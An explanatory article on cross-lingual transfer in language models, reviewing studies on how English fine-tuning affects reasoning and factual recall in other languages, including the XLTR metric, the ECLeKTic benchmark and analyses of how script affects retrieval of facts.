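# Does fine-tuning a language model in English improve its factual recall and its reasoning in other languages?

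## What it means for English training to transfer to another language

Cross-lingual transfer is an improvement or ability that a language model shows in one language because of training in another. Good training material is plentiful in English and scarce in most other languages, so developers would like to train a model in English and get the benefit everywhere. A model given extra training on English examples of a task often gets better at the same task in other languages. The improvement seems larger for pure reasoning tasks than for tasks that depend on facts, and researchers disagree about why.

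Suppose a model is trained on many English questions of two kinds, then asked both kinds in Chinese. English is called the source language and Chinese the target language. One kind of question is arithmetic, such as "What is 22 plus 23?" The other depends on facts, such as "Which of these animals are dangerous: a crocodile, an alligator or a pigeon?" To answer the first, the model needs the two numbers, which are in the question, and the rule for adding them. To answer the second, it must have learned elsewhere that crocodiles and alligators attack people and pigeons don't. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024; published at NAACL in April 2025) draws this contrast with a similar pair of questions.

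### Training, tokens and scripts

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes a little at a time. Most of this change happens in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. For leading models, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Most of what a model can recall about crocodiles, for example, comes from this stage.

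Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training, after pretraining, on examples of a particular task. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example comes with an answer, and the model learns to imitate it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for the good ones, which suits subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. GRPO, a common variant of RL, has the model write several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Continued pretraining instead trains a finished model on a large amount of additional plain text, often in a language it handles badly.

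Much of the research on transfer uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers than ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in the model. *LoRA* (2021) describes a method that freezes those weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. For example, Hu and colleagues do much of their work with LLaMA-2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023. A typical weight matrix in it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. At the setting they chose, LoRA leaves that matrix unchanged and trains two added matrices of 4,096 by 128, which together have about a million numbers.

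Before a language model reads text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The model reads and writes one token at a time. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and adds that the same content tends to take more tokens in other languages than in English.

Models read text as tokens, so a language's writing system, or script, matters more than a human reader might guess. Spanish and Indonesian are unrelated, but both use the Latin alphabet, so a person's name looks much the same in each and probably yields some of the same tokens. English and Persian share no letters, so their words share no tokens. The Chinese word for crocodile, 鳄鱼, looks nothing like the English one, and a model has to have learned that the two mean the same animal. The digits in "22 plus 23" usually stay the same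 in Chinese.

### Remembering a fact and using one

Hu and colleagues split reasoning tasks into two components. Knowledge retrieval means recalling facts that the model stored during training and that the question doesn't supply. Knowledge-free reasoning means reaching an answer using only the information and rules in the question. Most real questions need some of each, which makes the two hard to compare, so Hu and colleagues looked for questions in which they could vary how much recall was needed.

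StrategyQA, introduced in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), is a set of yes/no questions designed so that they never state the steps needed to answer them. One asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. To answer it, a solver has to think of looking up how many children or descendants each man had and then comparing the numbers. Geva and colleagues call the lookup steps retrieval and the comparison steps operations, and they had crowd workers write down the facts each question requires. For this question, the facts are that Caesar had three children, that Genghis Khan had sixteen, and that geneticists can trace the DNA of about one in 200 men alive today back to Genghis Khan.

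Printing those three facts above the question removes most of the need for recall, and the model can reach the answer (yes) by comparing them. Hu and colleagues run the same questions with none, one, two or all of the facts supplied. This design is useful because it varies how much the model must recall while keeping the subject and the correct answer fixed.

The conversion is not quite complete, because none of the three facts gives the number of Caesar's living descendants. A reader still has to assume that three children led to fewer living descendants than sixteen did. Hu and colleagues point to a clearer gap in another StrategyQA item, which asks whether one is likely to find a crucifix in Karachi. The supplied facts are that the crucifix is a Christian symbol and that most of Pakistan's population is Muslim, so the model still has to know that Karachi is in Pakistan.

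Translating a reasoning problem can also reintroduce the need for knowledge. Hu and colleagues give the example of a school arithmetic problem about counting tree frogs, poison frogs and wood frogs. In English, all three names contain the word "frog", which shows what to add up. In French, a tree frog is a *rainette*, and a model that has never learned that a *rainette* is a frog will get the sum wrong even if its arithmetic is sound.

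For this reason Hu and colleagues created the Knowledge-Free Reasoning Dataset (KFRD). Each question gives an input, a rule and four possible outputs to choose from. An arithmetic question gives the numbers 11 and 645 and the rule "addition", with 656 among the options. A symbolic question gives a short list of words and instructions such as swapping the second with the fifth. A logical question uses invented names, so knowledge about the world doesn't help. For example, if Alex is Aurora Vale and everything that is Aurora Vale is Omicron Delta, then Alex is Omicron Delta. GPT-4 drafted parallel templates in ten languages, people checked them, and a program filled them in.

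### Two questions inside "knowledge transfers"

A claim that knowledge does or doesn't transfer between languages may mean either of two things, and experiments on one do not settle the other.

Someone who asks whether English training transfers may be asking whether a question-answering skill trained in English works in another language on facts the model already holds. Hu and colleagues test this kind of transfer with StrategyQA, fine-tuning on 2,061 questions and testing on 228 others. The English training examples show the model how to handle a type of yes/no question, and perhaps how to combine several facts. They are not meant to teach it the facts themselves, such as those about Genghis Khan's children. If the model recalls these facts when tested in Chinese, it learned them in pretraining, possibly in English, Chinese or both.

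Transfer can also mean that a model taught a new fact only in English can recall it in another language. Testing this requires facts the model could not have learned any other way. *Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses invented ones. It assigns 400 made-up places to 20 made-up continents, so that Tempest Hollow, for instance, lies in Vividora. During fine-tuning, the model sees how the names translate (Tempest Hollow is *Sturmhain* in German). It also sees which continent each place is in, for all 400 places in English but only half of them in German. The test then asks, in German, about the other half. A model that answers correctly must have connected the English fact to the German name.

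With real facts, it is harder to control which languages the model has seen them in. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a method for continued pretraining that deletes particular facts from the Persian training text, trains the model on the rest, and then tests whether it can supply the missing facts in Persian from its English training text. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) leaves the training unchanged and takes facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages, then asks about them in the other eleven. One example is the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German films. This method assumes that a topic missing from one language's Wikipedia is also rare in the model's other training text in that language. The assumption is plausible, but people without access to the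 training data can't verify it.

Goldman and colleagues distinguish transfer of a skill from transfer of knowledge. They separately consider whether the knowledge is in the model's weights or in the prompt. Hu and colleagues vary where the knowledge is by placing facts above a question in the prompt.

Fine-tuning in English could improve a model's reasoning in Chinese without improving its factual recall. Suppose the model read plenty about Genghis Khan in Chinese during pretraining. Fine-tuning on StrategyQA in English might then make it much better at Chinese questions about him, because the reasoning skill carries over and the model already has the facts in Chinese. The same model could still fail to recall facts in Chinese about a place it had read about only in English.

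### Putting a number on transfer

To score transfer, Hu and colleagues use the cross-lingual transfer ratio, or XLTR:

$$\text{XLTR}(s,t) = \frac{\dfrac{|C_s \cap C_t|}{|C_s|} - A_r}{1 - A_r}$$

Here $s$ is the source language and $t$ the target language. $C_s$ is the set of questions the model answers correctly in the source language, and $C_t$ is the set it answers correctly in the target language. $C_s \cap C_t$ is the set it answers correctly in both, and vertical bars denote the number of questions in a set. $A_r$ is the accuracy of random choice, which is 1/2 for yes/no questions and 1/4 for questions with four options. Hu and colleagues force the model to pick one of the permitted answers, so it must guess when it doesn't know.

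In a hypothetical test of 228 yes/no questions, the size of the StrategyQA test, a model fine-tuned in English answers 194 correctly in English and 150 of those 194 correctly in Chinese. The raw share is 150/194, or 0.773. Subtracting the chance rate of 0.5 leaves 0.273, and dividing by 1 − 0.5 gives an XLTR of about 0.55.

The score falls from 0.773 to 0.55 because the formula removes the successes expected from guessing. If the model carries over a share $p$ of its English successes and guesses at random on the rest, the raw share is $p + (1-p)A_r$, and solving for $p$ gives the formula above. In the example, the model would carry over 106 of the 194 answers and guess at the other 88, getting 44 right by luck, for a total of 150. If each question had four options, guessing would account for fewer of the correct answers, and the same counts would give an XLTR of about 0.70.

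The calculation leaves out the 34 questions that the model missed in English, regardless of how it answered them in Chinese. A score of 1 means that the model answered every question it got right in English correctly in Chinese too, and a score of 0 means that it did no better on those questions in Chinese than a coin flip would.

Hu and colleagues adapted their measure from a ratio by Gao and colleagues, which subtracts the chance rate but does not then divide. Leaving out the division matters little for the questions about invented places, because with 20 continents to choose from the chance rate is only 0.05 and perfect transfer scores 0.95. On yes/no questions perfect transfer would score only 0.5, which the division corrects. Goldman and colleagues use the plain share without correcting for chance, which is reasonable for open-ended questions because a blind guess is almost never right.

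XLTR does not show whether the model transferred the answer from English or learned it separately from text in the target language.

### Three explanations

English training might help less with the crocodiles than with the sum for several reasons. Hu and colleagues favour the explanation that the model stores facts separately for each language but reasons with much the same internal machinery in all of them. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) develops another explanation, that the model sometimes has the fact available to every language but fails to retrieve it when the question is in a different language, especially one with a different script. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write out a reasoning trace (a series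 of intermediate steps, usually in English) before they answer, and concludes that the trouble mostly starts earlier, when the model misunderstands the question.

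## The view that reasoning is shared and facts are stored by language

Hu and colleagues favour the view that a model stores what it learned about Genghis Khan in English largely separately from what it learned about him in Chinese. On this view, fine-tuning in English would improve the reasoning that the model uses in every language, but when asked in Chinese, the model would not recall a fact it had seen only in English.

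If this view is right, a model fine-tuned in English on questions that supply all the facts it needs should do nearly as well on those questions in other languages, and transfer should fall as the questions require more recall. The training language should also matter little for reasoning, since examples in German or Hebrew would improve the same mechanisms as examples in English. Hu and colleagues tested each of these predictions. They also compared one model's internal activity across languages and found it more alike on reasoning questions than on factual ones.

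### Four small models and ten languages

The models were Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat and BigScience's BLOOMZ-MT-7B, each with about seven billion weights. The newest, Qwen-1.5, came out in February 2024, and all four are weak by the standards of late 2026. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored 40.88% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, where guessing would give 25%.

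Hu and colleagues fine-tuned each model with LoRA on English examples only, then tested it in English and in German, French, Italian, Russian, Polish, Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese and Japanese. They set the number of examples and training passes so that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat would reach at least 85% on each task in English, because a model that does badly in English has little to transfer.

The models had to pick one of the permitted answers, so they couldn't lose marks for replying in the wrong language or surrounding the answer with chat. They also couldn't write out intermediate steps, so these experiments measure only the reasoning a model can do before it produces its first word.

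Google Translate produced the non-English versions of the existing datasets. The budget didn't cover human translators, so GPT-4 graded a sample of 100 StrategyQA items per language and gave them 4.47 out of 5 overall. Poor translation probably lowered transfer somewhat throughout, but it probably doesn't explain the main result on StrategyQA, because the supplied facts also went through Google Translate and supplying them helped.

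### Supplying the facts

Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored around 50% on StrategyQA, no better than chance, even with the facts given above the question. Any success it later had in Russian or Chinese came only after training on English examples, although the underlying ability may well have come from pretraining.

For all four models and every target language, XLTR was significantly higher when the prompt supplied the facts than when the model had to recall them. With LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Hu and colleagues also varied the number of facts supplied, and transfer rose as they went from none to all of them. This graded pattern is better evidence than the simple contrast, because prompts with and without facts might differ in many other ways, including length and layout, and fewer of those differences would produce a steady rise as the model has less to recall.

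Suppose a model correctly answers the question about Caesar and Genghis Khan in English with no help, so it presumably has the relevant facts in its weights. It then gets the same question wrong in Polish, but right once it can read the facts in Polish. The model evidently understood the Polish question and could draw the comparison in Polish. It lacked the facts in Polish, or at least didn't know which facts to look for, since the supplied sentences reveal that too.

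Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment on QASC, a set of science questions that each require combining two facts. One question asks in what terms people generally describe climate, and the correct option is "local weather conditions". The supplied facts are that climate is a matter of temperature and moisture, and that local weather conditions, such as winds, temperature and moisture, drive the behaviour of fires. A model given both facts can connect them through the shared words "temperature and moisture", but a model given neither must already associate climate with weather in the language of the question. Transfer again improved as the model received more of the facts. Each question has eight options, so lucky guesses affect the results less than they do with yes/no questions.

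### Questions with nothing to recall

Supplying facts reduces the need for recall but doesn't eliminate it, as the question about a crucifix in Karachi showed. KFRD reduces that need further by using generated arithmetic, symbolic and logical questions.

| Part of KFRD | What the model has to do | English training examples | Passes through them | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Apply a mathematical operation to numbers from 0 to 999 | 8,000 | 4 | 800 |
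| Symbolic | Repeat, add, delete or reorder words in a short list | 2,000 | 1 | 500 |
| Logical | Pick the statement that follows from eight premises | 4,000 | 1 | 500 |

The arithmetic part covers the four basic operations, equality, sorting, and arithmetic and geometric progressions, with the same number of questions for each. The program that generates the questions picks the wrong options at random.

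Each symbolic question uses three to five words from a list of 100 simple English words and their translations. A third of the questions need one operation, a third need two and a third need three. For example, a two-step question might start with "river, apple, chair, moon" and require deleting the second word and then repeating the last, which gives "river, chair, moon, moon". Some wrong options come from swapping words in the original list. All the wrong options have the same length as the right one, so a model can't find the answer by counting words.

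The logical part uses six standard rules of inference, and the example about Alex, Aurora Vale and Omicron Delta uses the simplest of them. Another rule is proof by contradiction. Suppose that everything that is Aurora Vale is Omicron Delta, and that Alex is not Omicron Delta. If Alex were Aurora Vale, Alex would be Omicron Delta, which contradicts the second premise, so Alex is not Aurora Vale. Some of the wrong options reuse names from the premises, so a model can't succeed just by spotting a familiar name.

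After fine-tuning in English, XLTR on KFRD often exceeded 90% in seven of the nine target languages and sometimes approached 100%. On four-option questions, an XLTR of 90% means that, of the questions the model answered correctly in English, it also answered 92.5% correctly in the other language. The seven include German and Chinese, although German made up only 0.17% of LLaMA-2's pretraining text and Chinese 0.13%. The exceptions were Arabic and Hebrew, which each made up less than 0.005%. Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to the models' poor command of these two languages, since versions with extra training in them transferred far better.

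The fine-tuning was very light. At 64 examples per weight update, one pass through 2,000 symbolic examples comes to about 31 updates, and the logical part took about 62. So little training probably taught the model to use a reasoning ability it already had from pretraining, rather than building a new one. If so, the result fits the idea of shared reasoning machinery, because the English examples would only have to switch on something that the other languages already use. But the experiment would then show much less about whether a difficult reasoning skill learned from scratch in English would spread in the same way.

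### Older reasoning tests and their hidden facts

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on three existing datasets that they class as only seemingly knowledge-free, because the questions take some facts for granted. They used the purely arithmetical problems from ASDiv, a collection of school word problems. Coin Flip describes people who do or don't turn over a coin and asks whether it is still heads up. ProofWriter gives short facts and rules and asks what follows from them, and they used the problems that need one step of inference.

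In one ASDiv problem, Sam buys 13 adventure books and 17 mystery books at a school fair, 15 of them used, and the task is to find how many are new. The answer is 30 minus 15, but only a reader who knows that "new" means unused can work that out. Translation introduced the same flaw into the French frog problem.

Because ProofWriter uses real animals and ordinary names, a model told that Harry is a cat may conclude that Harry is an animal from what it learned in pretraining, without using the rules in the question. Translation can make this worse. Chinese has no articles, so "the squirrel likes the squirrel" may become the general statement that squirrels like squirrels, which a model might judge from what it knows about squirrels.

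These examples are convincing criticisms of the older datasets, but they also show that knowledge and language can be hard to separate. Knowing that "new" means "not used" is closer to knowing a word than to knowing a fact about the world. KFRD also depends on vocabulary, since a model has to know the French for "addition" or "delete the second word", but it requires far fewer words, and they recur in thousands of questions.

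Fine-tuning on such narrow material might cause the model to overfit, improving on the training examples but getting worse at everything else. Hu and colleagues checked for this by running MMLU again after each round. The model scored 40.88% before any fine-tuning, and its later scores ranged from 37.72%, after ProofWriter, to 46.85%, after StrategyQA with all facts supplied. The three parts of KFRD each raised the score by three to five points, so the training does not seem to have harmed the model's general knowledge.

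### Changing the language of training

All the results so far come from fine-tuning in English, which dominates the pretraining text of these models. The high transfer might therefore depend on using English as the source language. To test this, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on KFRD in German, Chinese, Arabic or Hebrew instead, and tested each version in all ten languages.

Training in Arabic or Hebrew gave slightly lower accuracy, most noticeably in arithmetic. The transfer ratio showed no significant difference between the training languages.

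The ratio is less informative here than it looks, because XLTR counts only the questions that the model got right in the source language. Suppose that a model answers 450 of the 500 logical questions correctly in English and 350 in Hebrew, and that the 350 are all among the 450. From English to Hebrew, the model gets 350 of the 450 questions right again, which gives an XLTR of about 0.70. From Hebrew to English, it gets all 350 right again, which gives an XLTR of 1. The model's weakness in Hebrew therefore lowers the score only when Hebrew is the target language.

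The accuracy figures are better evidence that reasoning is shared. Hebrew made up less than 0.005% of LLaMA-2's pretraining text, but a few thousand Hebrew examples taught it the task almost as well as English ones did. If the model reasoned separately in each language, fine-tuning in Hebrew should have improved its weak Hebrew reasoning and done little for its German.

### From lower transfer to separate storage

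Hu and colleagues take these results to support both shared reasoning and separate storage of facts, though they present their claim about where in the model these happen as a hypothesis. Shared reasoning has direct behavioural support, at least for simple tasks, because a model trained to reason in one language gets better at reasoning in others. The researchers infer separate storage from failures of recall, but a model that recalls a fact in English and not in Polish may have no Polish record of it, or it may have a single record that the Polish question doesn't retrieve.

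Their practical advice is that developers who want a model to know facts in many languages should include many languages in its training text, while those who want it to reason should care more about the quality of the reasoning examples than the number of languages. The advice about knowledge doesn't depend on the theory that facts are stored separately by language, because reading a fact in Polish should help a model recall it in Polish whether the fact wasn't stored at all or was stored but couldn't be retrieved. Given the Arabic and Hebrew results, the advice about reasoning applies only if the model already has a fair command of the target language.

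They acknowledge several limits. They tested only ten of the world's thousands of languages. They used only LLaMA-2 for the experiments on the training language, and only a handful of models for the rest. They also did not identify particular neurons responsible for reasoning or for storing facts.

Studies of newer models find a similar split between reasoning and knowledge. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on 1,000 English examples of scientific and mathematical reasoning improved at school mathematics in ten other languages. The models made no consistent gains in other subjects and sometimes got worse on questions about culture. Some of those questions were in English, so poor transfer between languages does not explain all of the failure. *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (2026) also reports better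 mathematics in Korean and Japanese after English-only distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one.

*x1* (2026) compares two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The one built on Qwen did much better than the one built on Llama at multilingual mathematics, but much worse on questions about food customs and other cultural knowledge. Mathematical skill and cultural knowledge can evidently vary independently, as Hu and colleagues would expect, but the comparison does not show whether a model stores its knowledge separately for each language. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) comes closer to that claim by describing a "language-binding effect" in which facts stay tied to the language of the question. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, treats the result on reasoning as a sign that reasoning is a separable module.

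### Why a procedure might generalise where a fact does not

The transfer experiments don't explain why pretraining would leave a model with reasoning that is shared across languages but facts that are stored separately in each. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) offer a possible reason in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They investigated which pretraining documents a model depends on when it answers a question, using two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and 40 mathematical ones.

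The obvious way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with influence functions, a technique from statistics:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is a training document and $\mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$ is the model's error in predicting that document. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ gives the change in the weights that raises this error fastest. The Hessian, $H$, describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ estimates how the weights would shift if the document counted for slightly more in training. The remaining factor, $\nabla_\theta f$, converts that shift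 into a change in $f$, the log probability the model gives its answer. A large positive score means that the document made the answer more likely.

The Hessian of a model with billions of weights is too big to compute, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC. They scored a sample of 5 million pretraining documents, each 512 tokens long, against every question. For mathematics, they used only question types that the model solved at least 80% of the time: two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines and simple linear equations.

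A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the other slope questions, even when the numbers differed. This pattern held in three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task. For most pairs of factual questions, a document that helped with one did not tend to help with the other. One worksheet on the order of operations was among the ten most influential documents for 11 of the 20 two-step sums. A pest-control company's page about house flies ranked sixth for a question about the name of a fly's larva and was not in the top ten for any other question.

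The influential documents also differed in content. Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question and found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found a complete answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. They found the answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, but these documents had little influence. For the slope questions, documents that showed the method ranked high, for instance one with a short JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). Such documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

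This plausibly explains why reasoning should cross languages more easily than facts. A model can learn how to find a slope from any of thousands of documents, and much of their content is formulae and program code, which look the same in a Chinese textbook as in an English one. It can learn the name of a fly's larva only from text that mentions it, and that text is in a particular language. However, Ruis and colleagues did not test mathematical questions in several languages, so it remains a conjecture that what is common to many documents is also common to many languages.

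The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation of their results: the models may rely for reasoning on rare documents missing from the sample, which covered only a small part of the pretraining text. They think this is unlikely because the influential documents were plainly relevant, and because control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show the pattern. Contrary to their expectations, the top documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones in the larger model. They also looked only at pretraining and, for reasoning, only at easy mathematics.

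Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) question the use of influence functions in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the sentences that link the two halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. At best, 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences linked the two halves. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names. Removing the linking sentences and retraining lowered accuracy on the facts by only three or four percentage points. Models apparently learn or guess many facts from scattered mentions, so the idea that a fact depends on a few documents that state it is too simple. The largest of these models was trained on 5.6 billion tokens, far fewer than a commercial model, and the test did not cover mathematical reasoning.

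Ruis and colleagues also found some evidence against the idea that facts are stored by language. One of the documents that most influenced the English answer about the tallest mountain was a Portuguese news report about an Everest climber, which gives the mountain's height. French and Spanish documents similarly influenced the answer about the capital of Belgium. They found eight such cases with the smaller model and four with the larger. They searched only for keywords that match across languages, such as "Everest", so they would have missed a Russian or Arabic document containing the same fact.

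## The view that facts are shared but hard to reach from another language

A Portuguese news report about Everest can influence a model's English answer, so models sometimes use a fact in a different language from the one they read it in. This is consistent with the account that Bandarkar and colleagues develop, in which the model has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it when asked in another language or script.

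People have similar trouble with names. Someone who knows a lot about Tchaikovsky but reads no Russian can't answer a question that calls him Чайковский. Once told who that is, they can answer it without learning anything new about the composer. If language models fail in the same way, hints that contain no new facts should recover many of the missing answers. Failures should also be most common when the question writes the key name in a different script from the text where the model learned the fact.

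### Facts from a single Wikipedia

ECLeKTic measures how often language models fail to transfer a fact from one language to another. Goldman and colleagues built the benchmark from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages. They sampled 100 articles per language from the July 2023 version of Wikipedia, all with at least 100 views that year. Google's Gemini model wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators then discarded questions about general knowledge and added context that a foreign reader would lack, such as specifying the Israeli version in a Hebrew question about the television series *Survivor*. This left 384 questions, ranging from 16 that originated in German to 64 in Hindi. Translating each into the other eleven languages brought the total to 4,608 test items.

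The benchmark's overall success score is the share of items that a model answers correctly in both the source language and the language of the item. Its transfer score is the share of the questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in the language of the item, as in XLTR but without the correction for guessing. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success of the eight models, at 41.6%, and a transfer score of 65.0%. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that it answered about 64% of the questions correctly in the source language. It therefore missed more than a third of the facts even in the language of the article, and it got about a third of the rest wrong when the language changed.

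GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had transfer scores between 60.8% and 67.0%, while four much smaller open models scored between 17.2% and 40.3%. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, transfer rose quickly up to 14 billion weights, but a model five times larger scored only about seven points higher. The largest models answered more questions overall, but mostly because they recalled more facts in the source language.

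Goldman and colleagues worried that articles found in only one Wikipedia might be unusually obscure. They built a second set of 964 questions from each Wikipedia's most viewed articles and asked each question only in languages whose Wikipedia lacked the article. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score on this set was 67.8%, close to the original result.

Its transfer score ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100% for German facts in Indonesian. These extremes are unreliable because each pair of languages had so few questions, but the broader pattern is clear. Facts transferred easily among the seven languages that use the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the other six. Japanese facts also transferred more easily into Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese, than into most other languages.

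Facts transferred well from Hindi into other languages, at 78.6% on average, but from other languages into Hindi at only 59.6%. The difference in script alone can't explain this gap, because it is the same in both directions. Something else must make Hindi questions harder, perhaps the model's weaker command of the language.

### Hints that contain no answer

Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash progressively stronger hints to find out whether the missing facts were in the model at all. The last column below is the first score divided by the second, as above.

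| What the prompt adds to the question | Right in both languages | Transfer score | Right in the source language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% | 62.3% | 55% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% | 64.4% | 55% |
| The name of the source language | 41.4% | 70.0% | 59% |
| The source language and the article's title in that language | 47.4% | 75.8% | 63% |
| The article's opening, in the source language | 94.3% | 96.0% | 98% |

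General advice made no significant difference. Naming the article's language and title raised the transfer score by 13.5 points, which fixed about a third of the failures. An article's title rarely states the answer to a question about it, so in many of these cases the model probably had the fact but could not retrieve it without the hint. But the hint also raised accuracy in the source language, from about 55% to 63%, so some of its benefit comes from aiding recall in general rather than from overcoming a language barrier.

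When the prompt contained the article's opening, the model answered almost every question correctly, even though the text and the question were usually in different languages. Goldman and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in retrieving the knowledge, since the model could use it across languages once it was supplied. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, found that large commercial models use supplied facts about equally well across languages, but small models do not. They took facts from non-English Wikipedias that were too recent to have been in the models' training data, and supplied each article together with an English article that lacked the fact. The commercial models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, did about equally well whichever language the question was in. Three open models with eight billion weights each did 12 to 18 points better when the question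 was in the same language as the article containing the fact. Models of that size may therefore fail on ECLeKTic even when they can recall the fact.

### What predicts a failure

Bandarkar and colleagues asked which differences between languages matter most. They ran five reasoning models on ECLeKTic and on MultiLoKo, a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.5-Air, Olmo-3.1-32B and two sizes of Qwen3. They then fitted a linear regression to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly:

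$$P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{script} + \beta_2\,\text{family} + \beta_3\,\text{language} + \beta_4\,\text{reading} + \dots$$

The first three variables record whether the language of the question and the source language of the fact share a script, belong to the same family, and are the same language. Each is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A Spanish question scores 0 on all three for a Hebrew fact, 1 on script only for an Indonesian fact, 1 on script and family for an Italian fact, and 1 on all three for a Spanish fact. The reading variable is the model's score on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test with versions in 122 language varieties. The remaining terms account for differences between the five models and for differences in question difficulty between source languages.

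A shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. A logistic regression, which suits yes/no outcomes better but is harder to interpret, gave almost the same figures. Neither language family nor language identity had a statistically significant effect after controlling for script.

If models stored facts separately by language, they should answer a question about a Spanish fact better in Spanish than in Italian. The regression found no reliable sign of this, which counts against that view. However, ECLeKTic provides limited data for detecting such an effect. Hebrew, Hindi and Korean each have a script that none of the other eleven languages uses, so for facts from those three, a question in the same script is always in the same language. Only the Latin-script languages, and to some extent Chinese and Japanese, can show whether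 script or language matters. The same pattern appears in MultiLoKo, which covers a wider range of languages, and this makes the result more credible.

Shared script might also be a proxy for how often a fact appears in a language's training text. A Portuguese footballer with no Spanish Wikipedia article may still appear on Spanish websites, and perhaps less often on Korean ones, so a model answering in Spanish might be recalling something it read in Spanish. Guo, Tsai and colleagues raise this problem about such tests in general in *LiveCLKTBench*, and build theirs from recent events that they first check the model doesn't know. The regression can't rule out this explanation, although the strong results for Indonesian, which is spoken far from Europe, count somewhat against it.

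Bandarkar and colleagues call script the main predictor of failed transfer after controlling for the model's ability and the question's difficulty. But the reading score accounts for more of the variation in accuracy than script does. An increase of one standard deviation in the reading score is associated with 8.8 more points on ECLeKTic, compared with 5.6 for the same increase in script match. Bandarkar and colleagues treat the reading score largely as a measure of the model's ability. To the extent that it also reflects how well a model reads the language of the question, it would support the view that models fail because they misunderstand the question.

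Similarly, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that the internal units associated with a language depend heavily on the script it is written in. Writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script produced internal patterns nearly separate from those for both the original script and English. Respelling a question in Latin letters may therefore not be enough to connect it to what a model has learned from English text.

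### Restoring the original name

A correlation with script doesn't show that a model has the fact, so Bandarkar and colleagues intervened in the reasoning traces, which these models write in English whatever the language of the question. They began the trace with a phrase such as "Okay, the key entity of the question in its source language is", followed by the entity's name written in that language, and let the model continue. In a control condition, the trace began with a similar phrase but did not give the name.

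The table gives the percentage of ECLeKTic questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Different script, control | Different script, name given | Same script, control | Same script, name given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3 | 20.7 | 24.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1 | 28.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6 | 24.7 | 30.1 | 31.2 |

On average, the name added 2.1 points when the question and the fact were in different scripts and 0.5 points otherwise. Since the name isn't the answer, the additional correct answers mostly came from facts already in the model. The gain was larger across scripts, as the script account predicts, but it was small. The three models initially did about 6.5 points worse across scripts than within them, and restoring the name reduced that gap to about 5 points, a reduction of less than a quarter.

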